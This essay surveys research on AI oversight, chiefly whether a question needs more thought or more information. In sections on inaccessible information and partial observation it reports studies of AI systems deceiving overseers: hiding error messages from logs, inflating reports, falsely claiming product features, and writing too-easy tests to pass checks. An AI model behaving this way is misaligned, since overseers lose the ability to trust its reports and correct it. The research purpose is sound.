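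The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much skilled work relies on methods that work for unexplained reasons, and partly on whether developers need to train AI on ratings at all. Dai asked why they couldn't train it to imitate the amplified overseer's decisions, since an imitator isn't rewarded for finding actions that she misjudges. Christiano agreed that imitation would remove this part of the problem, though developers would still have to check that the imitator hadn't learned something dangerous. He doubted that systems trained by imitation alone could keep up with systems trained on rewards.

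### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano gave a more general account of what an overseer can and can't get out of a model. He calls information accessible if developers can get it by checking it directly, through transfer, or by combining the two. Transfer occurs when a model trained on answers developers can check also answers other questions correctly.

Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can check its predictions by waiting for her to speak. To predict her words well, the model has probably formed some picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check that picture, and training the model to predict speech doesn't teach it to describe the picture. Some information falls between these two cases. A model trained to predict events a day ahead may also correctly predict events a year ahead, but Christiano was unsure how far such transfer would go.

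Developers could also train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, and reward answers that are plausible and consistent. A model could do well under this training by reporting what it has worked out about Alice, or by giving whichever answer will most satisfy its trainers. If the model understands people well, the second approach scores at least as high, because the model can give true answers whenever someone is able to check. The second approach may also be easier to learn, since the model doesn't need to translate its picture of Alice into words.

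Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means giving two versions of something to different customers and comparing a measured result. The company would damage everything it didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, customers and regulators would turn against it, and it would stop doing research and become unable to hire. He feared that people who could direct AI only toward checkable goals would be at a similar disadvantage. To direct AI toward human flourishing, they need particular facts about how well things are going, while a dangerous AI needs only a long-term goal that is easy to check, such as producing paperclips, and can use everything it knows to pursue that goal.

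Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough alone, because they would eventually need knowledge that amplification never produces. For example, a trained model can learn something like an experienced programmer's sense that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. That sense comes from very many examples, and its only justification may be that it has predicted well. A tree of assistants who reason in words might never arrive at it. Christiano still considered amplification the best concrete strategy at the time.

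This limit differs from the one in Mahran's lemma. Developers have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an ideal reasoner could read the model's knowledge from them. A question that the model can answer is therefore computation-limited for an overseer who has the weights, even if nobody knows how to extract the answer. It may be information-limited for a customer who sees only the model's replies.

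One reader of Christiano's argument questioned whether a model can correctly report what Alice is "really" thinking, since there may be no single fact of the matter. If so, people can only ask for a useful description. Another reader pointed out that correct transfer is of little use if developers can't distinguish it from incorrect transfer. This is a serious problem for Christiano's second route, because developers would rely on transfer exactly where they can't check it.

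A third reader suspected that safety and performance trade off, so that any way of getting at the information would either make the system less capable or create a new way to attack it. A more optimistic reader pointed out that proposals for long deliberation already assume that human reasoning stays reliable well beyond the cases people have checked. If AI reasoning is just as reliable, the AI's goals are a greater danger than its knowledge.

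In 2021 Christiano and colleagues restated the problem as eliciting latent knowledge, or training an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A thief takes the diamond and fools the cameras, so the recording shows nothing wrong, but the AI can tell what happened. Developers want the AI to report the theft, but training it on human judgments of recordings might instead teach it to report what a person watching would believe. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) described the problem as unsolved.

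*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expresses the hope that the AI's internal processing will reveal a lie. If an overseer asks about a plan's side effects and the AI decides to hide one, that decision should appear somewhere in its processing. The paper considers this tractable in principle but leaves open whether it will work in practice.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

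Lang and colleagues analyze mathematically what happens when the AI sees everything and the overseer rating it doesn't. In their main example, an AI assistant installs graphics software, and the overseer sees only a log file. The assistant can add a short instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the overseer can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

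Suppose she scores a skipped installation 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If she believes a silent log means a hidden failure with probability *p*, she scores it −6*p*. Hiding a failure then earns more than showing it whenever −6*p* is greater than −5, which happens when *p* is below about 83 percent. Lang and colleagues trained simple simulated assistants with various values of this kind, and the assistants switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted.

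Too much suspicion causes a different failure. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default. If the overseer assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print a long report that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

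They call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and prove that ordinary training on ratings leads to at least one of them whenever it settles on the wrong behavior. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation. It starts from a simple identity:

average rating = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If no behavior is both the highest rated and truly the best, the highest-rated behavior has a higher average rating than the best one but a lower true value, so its rating minus its true value must be larger. This means the overseer either overestimates it more than she does the best behavior, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

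The problem disappears in the unrealistic case where the overseer is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the assistant chooses its actions and how the environment works. She can then calculate the assistant's average performance without looking at the log.

Developers might do better if they knew what the overseer believed when she gave each rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, some raters thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only hovering in front of it. Developers who knew this could have the training process credit the high rating to grasping, which the raters thought they saw, instead of to hovering.

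This approach separates the two ingredients of a rating, prediction and value. The overseer's rating of 6 for action A combines her 60 percent with the values she places on success and failure. If developers know the 60 percent, they know that

0.6 × success + 0.4 × failure = 6

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. But if she also rates an action at 2 when she gives it a 20 percent chance of success, then 0.2 × success + 0.8 × failure = 2, and only 10 for success and 0 for failure satisfy both equations. An AI that has learned those values can combine them with its own estimate of 10 percent and choose B, even though the overseer never hears about the bankruptcy.

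Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ratings determine the overseer's values completely if her beliefs about what she observes are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Her beliefs aren't varied enough in the graphics software example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Her ratings therefore show only how she values the two cases on average. When Lang and colleagues gave the training process the overseer's exact beliefs, it found the best behavior in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. Real people's beliefs are much harder to specify. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent them but haven't tested the idea.

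People also overlook evidence they could have obtained. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect, even though they could have learned more by running a different test. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

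### Letting the overseer see the consequences

If it is safe to try an action, the overseer can watch its early effects before she rates it. For example, if the bankruptcy delays A's first delivery, she may notice and lower her rating. Christiano argues that letting her watch first puts little burden on developers, because they can first show her any data they could use to train the AI. But when she compares two actions, she can often try only one and has to guess how the other would have gone. The early effects can also mislead her, as the disabled alarms would.

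In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace real consequences with simulated ones. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who could not see important features of the products and had to ask. Under ordinary training, the chatbot was rewarded for the shopper's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and it learned to claim that televisions had an 8K screen when none did. Under the new method, a language model simulated the purchase and its outcome before the rating. The same language model also played the shopper and gave the ratings in both kinds of training.

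The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate or is the chatbot's own model of the world. They had 200 people shop with help from the trained chatbots. The utility score in the table is −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

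| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so their immediate ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them.

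These results concern facts that somebody already had. The chatbot could read a table of the products' true features, and buyers later learned whether their product met the requirement. If a simulator accounts for the bankruptcy, it will show action A failing nine times out of ten, and the overseer's ratings will average 1. The ratings will still average 6 if the simulator uses only the original 60 percent. Liang and colleagues also caution that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

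By contrast, MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, bases approval on foresight alone. Besides the loan applications, they tested it on a programming task in which a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model when the program passed, so the model learned to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends on how good they look to the overseer, so making them easy earns the model no extra reward later.

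Simulated outcomes can restore the incentive that MONA removes. In the loan experiment, the model learned to signal nationality even though the decision that set its score was only simulated. The shopping simulator avoided this because nothing the chatbot said could change whether a television had an 8K screen. An overseer who uses simulated outcomes therefore has to keep the AI's later work out of the simulation, or judge that work separately.

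MONA doesn't give the overseer any facts that she lacks. After the bankruptcy she would still rate A at 6 and B at 5, and an AI trained with MONA would still choose A. But the AI would no longer have an incentive to use earlier steps to keep her from finding out.

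## Telling the two apart by analysis before deliberating

An overseer who has a thousand hours for a question can use the first hour to check whether thinking for the other 999 could settle it. She can check in several ways, each of which can mislead her.

### Describing two situations that fit the evidence

Mahran's lemma, that no verdict can differ between situations that look alike, suggests a simple procedure:

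1. List all the evidence in hand.
2. Describe a complete situation in which that evidence would exist and the answer is yes.
3. Describe another in which the same evidence would exist and the answer is no.
4. Check that both situations are really possible.

If two situations fit the available information but give different answers, no deliberation will decide between them. Finding two such situations for the bracket takes a few minutes. The metal's grain could be sound and the bracket last ten years, or the grain could be flawed and the bracket break in year six. The file doesn't record the grain, so both situations fit the file, and the difference between them suggests examining the grain.

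Step 4 is the hard part. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is a prime number. Any of his readers could have described one world in which it is prime and another in which it isn't. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so no possible world fits the first description. An overseer would make the same mistake if she imagined the bracket snapping under its first load when the dimensions and strength in the file rule that out. The snapping would be consistent with what she had noticed so far, but not with all the evidence. A hasty reasoner will therefore call too many questions information-limited.

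Real cases are a safer basis than imagined ones. If the records for an older alloy include two brackets with identical paperwork, and one lasted while the other cracked, then that paperwork is compatible with either outcome. Without such a pair, the analyst can describe each imagined situation in enough numerical detail for someone to calculate what evidence it would produce.

The test can also fail in the other direction, because she may not think of the second situation. If she has never heard that hydrogen can make some metals brittle, she can't describe the bracket failing that way, and she may conclude that the file settles the question. Mahran proves a related result: if two situations look the same to an observer, her report about her own blind spots will also be the same in both, so no one can learn from her report that the situations differ. She can learn of the blind spot only from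 someone who can tell them apart. So it helps to have a person with different training, or an opposing AI debater, look for the second situation. A description of one overlooked way to fail is short enough for a judge to read and check.

If the overseer has to choose an action, not knowing which situation is real matters only when the two have different best actions. If the bracket lasts eleven years in one situation and twelve in the other, she can approve it without knowing which is real. But if approval is right in one and wrong in the other, her error rates in the two add up to 100 percent, because she approves equally often in both, so at least one rate is 50 percent or more. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a recent result by Jhawar and Wang that bounds the error of any rule for choosing an action in cases of this kind.

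### Two causal stories behind the same records

Overseers often have to judge what would happen if someone took an action. For many such questions, researchers in causal inference have turned the two-situation test into an algorithm.

Suppose an AI proposes that a company coat all its brackets, and supports the proposal with records of old ones. Half of the old brackets were coated. Of those, 80 percent lasted ten years, compared with 20 percent of the uncoated ones. The overseer wants to know whether 80 percent of the brackets would last ten years if the company coated them all.

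In one story, the coating protects the metal. The company chose at random which brackets to coat, and the coating raises each one's chance of lasting from 20 to 80 percent. In another, the coating does nothing. One of the company's two plants uses good metal and coats its brackets, while the other uses poor metal and leaves its brackets uncoated. Brackets from the first plant would last 80 percent of the time and those from the second 20 percent, whether or not they were coated. The records don't say which plant made which bracket.

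| | Coating protects | Coating does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Coated and lasted | 40% | 40% |
| Coated and cracked | 10% | 10% |
| Uncoated and lasted | 10% | 10% |
| Uncoated and cracked | 40% | 40% |
| Would last if the company coated every bracket | 80% | 50% |

The records can show only the first four rows, which are identical in the two stories, so neither more records of this kind nor more thought can settle whether the figure is 80 or 50 percent. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, give smoking as an example. Smoking might be correlated with lung cancer because it causes the disease, or because a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Without further assumptions, both explanations fit the statistics, but quitting would help only if smoking causes the disease.

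Researchers write P(lasts | coated) for the share of coated brackets that last in the records, and P(lasts | do(coat)) for the share that would last if someone coated them all. They state their assumptions in a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and a mark wherever two variables share a hidden cause. An effect is identifiable if the diagram and the observed probabilities determine it, meaning that any two models with the same diagram and the same observed probabilities give the effect the same value (Huang and Valtorta, *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*). One pair of such models that give different values is enough to show that an effect isn't identifiable. The two stories about the coating are such a pair if the diagram allows coating to affect lifespan and also allows a hidden cause of both.

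The records still narrow the range. Of all the brackets, 40 percent had a coating and lasted, and 10 percent had a coating and cracked. Coating every bracket would not have changed those results. Nobody knows how the other half would have done with a coating. So if the company had coated them all, between 40 and 90 percent would have lasted, and the overseer can reject any plan that needs 95 percent.

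### Calculating an effect without an experiment

One more column in the records can make the effect calculable. Suppose they also show whether each bracket stayed dry, since damp metal corrodes and cracks sooner:

| | Stayed dry | Lasted, if dry | Lasted, if damp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coated | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Uncoated | 20% | 40% | 15% |

These figures agree with the earlier ones. For coated brackets, 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80 percent. The overseer also has to make some assumptions. The coating affects a bracket's lifespan only by keeping it dry, the quality of the metal doesn't affect whether it stays dry, and no other hidden cause connects dryness with either the coating or the lifespan. She can then calculate the effect in steps:

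1. The coating raises the chance of staying dry from 20 to 80 percent. By assumption, nothing hidden affects both, so this difference is the coating's own effect.
2. Comparing dry brackets with damp ones directly would be misleading, because most of the dry ones came from the plant with better metal. She compares them separately among coated and uncoated brackets, then averages the two groups, which are equally large. If all brackets were dry, (85 + 40) / 2 = 62.5 percent would last. If all were damp, (60 + 15) / 2 = 37.5 percent would.
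3. If the company coated every bracket, 80 percent would stay dry and 20 percent would be damp, so 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 57.5 percent would last.

With no coating at all, the same calculation gives 42.5 percent. The coating therefore accounts for 15 of the 60 percentage points that separate coated from uncoated brackets in the records, and the plants account for the rest. This method is known as the front-door formula:

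P(lasts | do(coat)) = Σ P(*m* | coated) × [Σ P(lasts | *m*, *x*) × P(*x*)]

where *m* is dry or damp and *x* is coated or uncoated. No one had to coat a single bracket to get the answer. Yet many people would look at these records, see that the two plants differ in a way nobody recorded, and conclude that only an experiment could help.

An algorithm can find such calculations automatically. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes a modern version. The algorithm keeps the outcome and the variables that influence it other than through the action, and groups together any that share hidden causes. For each group, it tries to set aside every variable outside the group, one at a time. Setting a variable aside deletes every arrow into it, along with its links to hidden causes. The algorithm can't set a variable aside if that variable affects, directly or indirectly, another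 variable that is also linked to it through hidden causes.

In the original records, the algorithm gets stuck immediately. It can't set the coating aside, because lifespan is an effect of the coating and also shares a hidden cause with it, the plant. With the extra column, the algorithm can set dryness aside first, which cuts the path from coating to lifespan. Lifespan is then no longer an effect of the coating in the remaining diagram, so the algorithm can set the coating aside too. Each step only deletes links, so it can never block a later step. The algorithm therefore never has to go back and try a different order, and it runs quickly even on large diagrams. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) provides software for this kind of calculation.

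When the algorithm fails, no other method can succeed with the same diagram and data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published three rules for such calculations, the do-calculus, in 1995 and conjectured that they were enough to derive every effect that can be derived. This was proved independently in 2006 by Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, and by Huang and Valtorta. Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* extended the result to effects within a subgroup. When the algorithm fails, a pair of disagreeing models exists, so the overseer knows that the question is information-limited given that diagram and those data. A failed attempt to prove a theorem, by contrast, usually leaves open whether someone cleverer could prove it.

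Experts can still misjudge what the data can determine. The original work included both the algorithm and a shortcut for spotting failures directly from the diagram. The algorithm was correct, but Shpitser reported in 2023 that the shortcut was wrong as stated, after Ema Perkovic showed him a counterexample. In a diagram with two possible interventions, the data don't determine the effect of the second one alone, but a formula gives the joint effect of both. The shortcut wrongly classifies the joint effect as undetermined. Anyone who relied on it would have called for an experiment to answer a question that existing data could settle.

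Even a perfect experiment cannot answer some causal questions. Suppose the company randomly chooses which brackets to coat and confirms the figures of 57.5 and 42.5 percent. A particular coated bracket lasts, and someone asks whether it would have lasted without the coating. If every bracket that survives uncoated would also survive coated, the chance is 42.5 / 57.5, or about 74 percent. If the coating instead ruins exactly the brackets that would have survived without it, the chance is zero. Both possibilities fit the experiment, because nobody can observe the same bracket with and without a coating. Shpitser and Pearl also provide algorithms that determine which of these "what if" questions experimental results can answer.

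### Where the diagram comes from

All these conclusions depend on the diagram, which must come from expert judgment or earlier experiments. The original records give 80 percent under a diagram without the hidden cause, 50 percent under one without an arrow from coating to lifespan, and no answer under one that includes both. The records can't show which diagram is right.

The dependence on the diagram is easier to miss when the algorithm succeeds. If the coating also seals small scratches, it affects lifespan in a way that doesn't involve dryness. The correct diagram then has an extra arrow, and the records no longer determine the effect. Someone using the old diagram would still get 57.5 percent, with no warning. The algorithm also treats the observed percentages as exact, but percentages from fifty brackets could be well off.

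An overseer can run the algorithm on every diagram that informed people find plausible. If the answers are close together, she can settle the question by calculation. If they differ, she has to find out which diagram is correct. That may take an experiment, or it may be enough to ask the plant managers how they decided which brackets to coat.

### What an answer is worth

Many open questions don't need an answer, because the decision would be the same either way. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard proposed measuring an observation by how much it is expected to improve a decision, a measure known as the value of information. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to calculations, and this measure is known as the value of computation.

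Suppose approving a design gains 100 if the design is sound and loses 200 if it is flawed, while rejecting it gains nothing. The overseer thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a flaw.

- If she approves now, she can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.
- If a perfect test first revealed whether the design was flawed, she would approve only sound designs and could expect 0.7 × 100 = 70. The test is worth 60.
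- Suppose instead that a full analysis of the file would change her estimate to either 10 or 50 percent, with equal probability. At 10 percent, approval is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. At 50 percent, it is worth −50, so she would reject the design and get 0. The average is 35, which makes the analysis worth 25.
- After the analysis, a perfect test would raise her expected result from 35 to 70. It is then worth the remaining 35.

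Whether she should think, test or do both depends on what they cost. If the analysis costs 5 and the test costs 40, the possible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected result after costs |
|---|---|
| Approve now | 10 |
| Analyze, then decide | 30 |
| Test, then decide | 30 |
| Analyze and always test | 25 |
| Analyze, and test only if the chance of a flaw comes out at 50% | 35 |

The last plan is best because the analysis shows when the test is needed. At 10 percent the test would improve her expected result by 20, which is less than it costs, but at 50 percent the improvement would be 50.

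Real tests make mistakes. If the test gives the right result 90 percent of the time for both sound and flawed designs, she will correctly approve 63 percent of all designs and wrongly approve 3 percent. Her expected result is 63 − 6 = 57, so the test is worth 47 instead of 60. The value of perfect information is therefore the most any test could be worth.

A question can also be far from settled and still not be worth thinking about. In this example, approval is the better choice as long as the chance of a flaw is below one in three. If the analysis could move her estimate only to 28 or 32 percent, she would approve either way, so the analysis would be worth nothing. Measuring her uncertainty in bits wouldn't reveal this, because log loss doesn't depend on what she stands to gain or lose.

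The value of computation is harder to estimate than the value of a test, because she has to predict what she might conclude before she has done the thinking. An early paper on the subject, *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, defines the value of a calculation through the probabilities a reasoner might hold afterward. She can estimate these from records of earlier work. Suppose she had given 40 earlier designs a 30 percent chance of a flaw, and the full analysis moved half of them to about 10 percent and half to about 50. For the next such design, she can reasonably expect either result with about equal chance. The possible results, weighted by their likelihood, also have to average 30 percent, so if she expects the analysis to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now.

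Calculating the value of more thinking itself takes thought, so practical methods use shortcuts. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), a paper on how people and AI models decide when to stop, describes a rule in which the reasoner considers only the next step and continues as long as the expected improvement from another unit of thinking outweighs the effort it takes. Because the reasoner applies the rule before knowing the outcome, worthwhile effort can still end in failure.

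If she looks only one step ahead, she may stop too early. Suppose she needs three days to build a computer model of the bracket and an hour to run it. Building the model gives her no information about whether the bracket will crack, so if she considered only that step, she would not start. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which discusses how to apply such ideas to language models, notes that the value of a computation also depends on the later computations it makes possible.

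An overseer who delegates the thinking to AI can't assume that it will put the most effort where the stakes are highest. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Fan and colleagues found in 2026 that when AI models had to divide a fixed amount of reasoning among several problems, the number of points each problem was worth only weakly affected how they divided it. The overseer may have to decide for herself how much reasoning each question gets.

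### How health services price a trial

Health systems face the same choice between approving now and testing first. A new treatment may look better than the old one on current evidence, but another trial could show that it isn't. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to the evidence that new medical tests need, explains that the value of perfect information is the most a health system should pay for further evidence on such a decision.

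Analysts start with a model of what each treatment costs and how much it helps patients. They run it many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. If they must choose one treatment for all the runs, they choose the one with the best average result. Choosing the best treatment separately in each run would give a higher average, and the difference is the value of perfect information per patient.

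They then multiply by the number of patients the decision affects. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* used Dutch figures of 1,384 patients a year with one form of the disease and 250 with the other, over ten years, and discounted future patients by 4 percent a year. This is equivalent to more than 13,000 patients today, so perfect information worth €100 per patient would be worth more than €1.3 million in total.

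The totals can vary greatly between decisions. *Early cost-effectiveness of tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (TIL) for second line treatment* compared two melanoma treatments, the drug ipilimumab and a therapy that uses immune cells from the patient's own tumor. The cell therapy was both cheaper and more effective in 56 percent of the simulated cases. The value of perfect information was almost €3 million, so a €5 million trial would not have been worth funding for this decision alone.

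The result also depends on what the analysts count as a benefit. *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder* put the value of perfect information at £36 million if a successful treatment is worth £28,000, and at £98 million if a year of life in full health is worth £20,000. A second analysis reversed the order, giving £77 million by the first measure and £40 million by the second. All four figures are large, and the evaluation concluded that more research was worthwhile.

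Analysts can also calculate the value of learning just one uncertain quantity, which helps them decide what a trial should measure. A British trial of feeding tubes for cancer patients planned to do this for the treatments' effectiveness, their costs and patients' quality of life. Its protocol, *A feasibility study incorporating a pilot randomised controlled trial of oral feeding*, says that small values would suggest no further research is needed, but that what counts as small is a matter of judgment.

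According to *Value of information*, an interim analysis of a trial in elderly patients, two pilot studies in the United Kingdom had used value-of-information analysis to set research priorities. The researchers used it to help decide whether to continue their own trial, apparently the first published use of this kind. They chose to continue, but they also relied on the ordinary rules of statistical inference, and warned that information being worth more than the research costs doesn't by itself justify continuing.

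These calculations can estimate the value of resolving an uncertainty only if the analysts included it in the model. If the analysts leave out a side effect, the calculated value of looking for it is zero, just as an overseer who hasn't heard of hydrogen damage can't describe a bracket failing from it.

They can also overstate the value of a trial if the analysts haven't finished analyzing the existing studies. In the design example, the perfect test seems to justify its cost of 40, but an analysis costing 5 might show that the test is worth only 20.

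## Finding out by trying: how answers respond to more thinking

An overseer who can't tell by analysis whether a question needs more thought or more information can think about it for a while and see whether her answers improve. If they keep improving, she has a reason to continue, but if they stop, she may suspect that a fact is missing. An effort curve makes this test precise by plotting the share of correct answers against the effort spent on them.

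Researchers first tried to collect such data from people. In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues gathered quick and slow judgments about rough numerical estimates and the truth of political statements. They hoped to predict the slow judgments from the quick ones, but reported serious limitations in their data. Effort curves are much easier to measure for AI models, because researchers can set how long a model thinks and ask it the same question many times.

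Drawing the curve requires knowing the correct answers. The overseer doesn't know whether her bracket will last, so she has to rely on curves from similar questions whose answers are known, or watch her own answers change without knowing whether they are improving.

### Longer reasoning without the facts

Reasoning models are language models that write out their thinking before they answer. Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on what such thinking can achieve, and also tested 14 of these models on three sets of factual questions, to be answered from memory. They lengthened the thinking by raising a built-in effort setting or budget, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

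Longer thinking brought most models little or no consistent gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percentage points on one set when its effort went from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on another set when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget had often cut off their reasoning.

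Wrong answers often became more common when models thought for longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because the models declined fewer questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new errors were on questions that it had declined at lower effort. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right. If it answers 60 after thinking for longer and still gets only 20 right, its accuracy across all 100 questions is unchanged, but its errors double from 20 to 40. Two models made fewer errors with longer thinking, but mostly because they declined more questions.

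In one example from the transcripts, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a scientific society had honored a certain person. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and gave up. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended with "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini questions about hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With the tool, more effort raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut its wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The improvement with the tool may not come from reasoning alone, since a model that works for longer can also run more searches. A test of what thinking contributed would keep the documents the model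 had found fixed and vary only how long it thought about them.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

All 14 of those models date from 2025, and a later study found that wrong answers from memory often have another cause. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the part of the article leading up to the fact and having it supply the rest. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking it four questions without the article. For example, a model might be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but be unable to name the band that played its first gig there.

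GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking let models built for reasoning recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. So when a model has stored the relevant fact, many questions that seem limited by information are limited by computation, at least if the fact comes from a source as prominent as Wikipedia.

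This is compatible with the flat curves that Zhao and colleagues found. Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking at all, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared long thinking with shorter thinking. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that switching thinking on can help. An effort curve may rise steeply at first and be flat over the range that a study measures.

Thinking can also make a model lose a correct answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to trivia questions with and without thinking, and found questions that a model answered correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. The paper attributes many of these errors to instability in the thinking rather than to a missing fact. For example, a model that is unsure of a fact may confuse one name with another.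 *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), a broader review of research on reasoning, notes that models often continue after reaching a correct solution and sometimes change it into a wrong one. A drop in accuracy with more thinking therefore doesn't show that the fact was missing.

### More thinking compared with a useful hint

Researchers can learn more if they vary the evidence as well as the effort. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, did this with eight small reasoning models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions:

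1. They took an unfinished chain of reasoning and had the model complete it eight times. The share of correct completions measures how promising that point in the reasoning is.
2. If at least one completion succeeded, they classified the point as an execution bottleneck, where the model can reach the answer but doesn't do so reliably. If none succeeded, they classified it as a knowledge bottleneck.
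3. They took chains that had led to wrong answers and cut them off at 20, 50, 80 or 90 percent of their length. There they added a prompt to reconsider ("Wait, is that correct?"), a relevant hint that did not reveal the answer, or a hint meant for an unrelated problem.
4. They had the model continue from each version and compared the success rates.

At knowledge bottlenecks, a prompt to reconsider raised the success rate modestly, while a relevant hint raised it far more. Unrelated hints did little, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding text. Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics. Larger models generally made better use of the hints.

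A success rate of zero suggests that a model lacks knowledge but doesn't prove it. If each completion has a 2 percent chance of success, eight completions will all fail 85 percent of the time (0.98⁸), and 64 will all fail 27 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues tested 76 points where the first eight completions had failed, and found that 28 of them had produced at least one success by the 64th completion. Even at those 28 points, hints helped much more than prompts to reconsider. The researchers therefore say that their label describes what a model can reliably reach with limited reasoning, and doesn't mean that the information is absent.

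The label can also be wrong in the other direction. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random has a 99.6 percent chance of being right at least once in eight tries, so the point will almost always count as an execution bottleneck even if the model knows nothing. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the multiple-choice options on the science questions.

The science hints mainly supplied facts, while the mathematics hints described a strategy for solving the problem. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need a strategy, so the mathematics problems were computation-limited even where every completion failed. The experiment separates cases that a model can solve by itself from those where it needs help, which may be a fact or an idea.

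Lee and colleagues then trained a small model to pause its reasoning and ask stronger models short questions, without showing them the original problem. On 1,158 hard problems, the share it solved within eight attempts rose from 21 to 46 percent. In a smaller test, they compared asking with further thinking at the points where the model chose to ask. Asking raised the success rate by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while further thinking made essentially no difference. A model can therefore learn to identify, at least on average, when its thinking has stopped helping.

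### A theory of the plateau

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates the exact shape of an effort curve in a simplified case. A model has to work out *D* unknown numbers from *L* examples, each of which gives one equation relating those numbers. It starts from a guess of zero and improves the guess by applying the same correction rule at each step. It learned this rule from *M* earlier tasks of the same kind.

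Write α for *L*/*D*, the number of examples per unknown, and τ for *M*/*D*, the number of training tasks per unknown. If α is below 1, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so many different solutions fit every example. Provided that τ is above a certain threshold, the error then settles at

error = (1 − α)(τ − 1) / (τ − 2 − σ²)

where σ² is the noise in the training data and the error before any reasoning is 1. Takanami and Pehlevan call this the saturation regime and describe it as information-limited.

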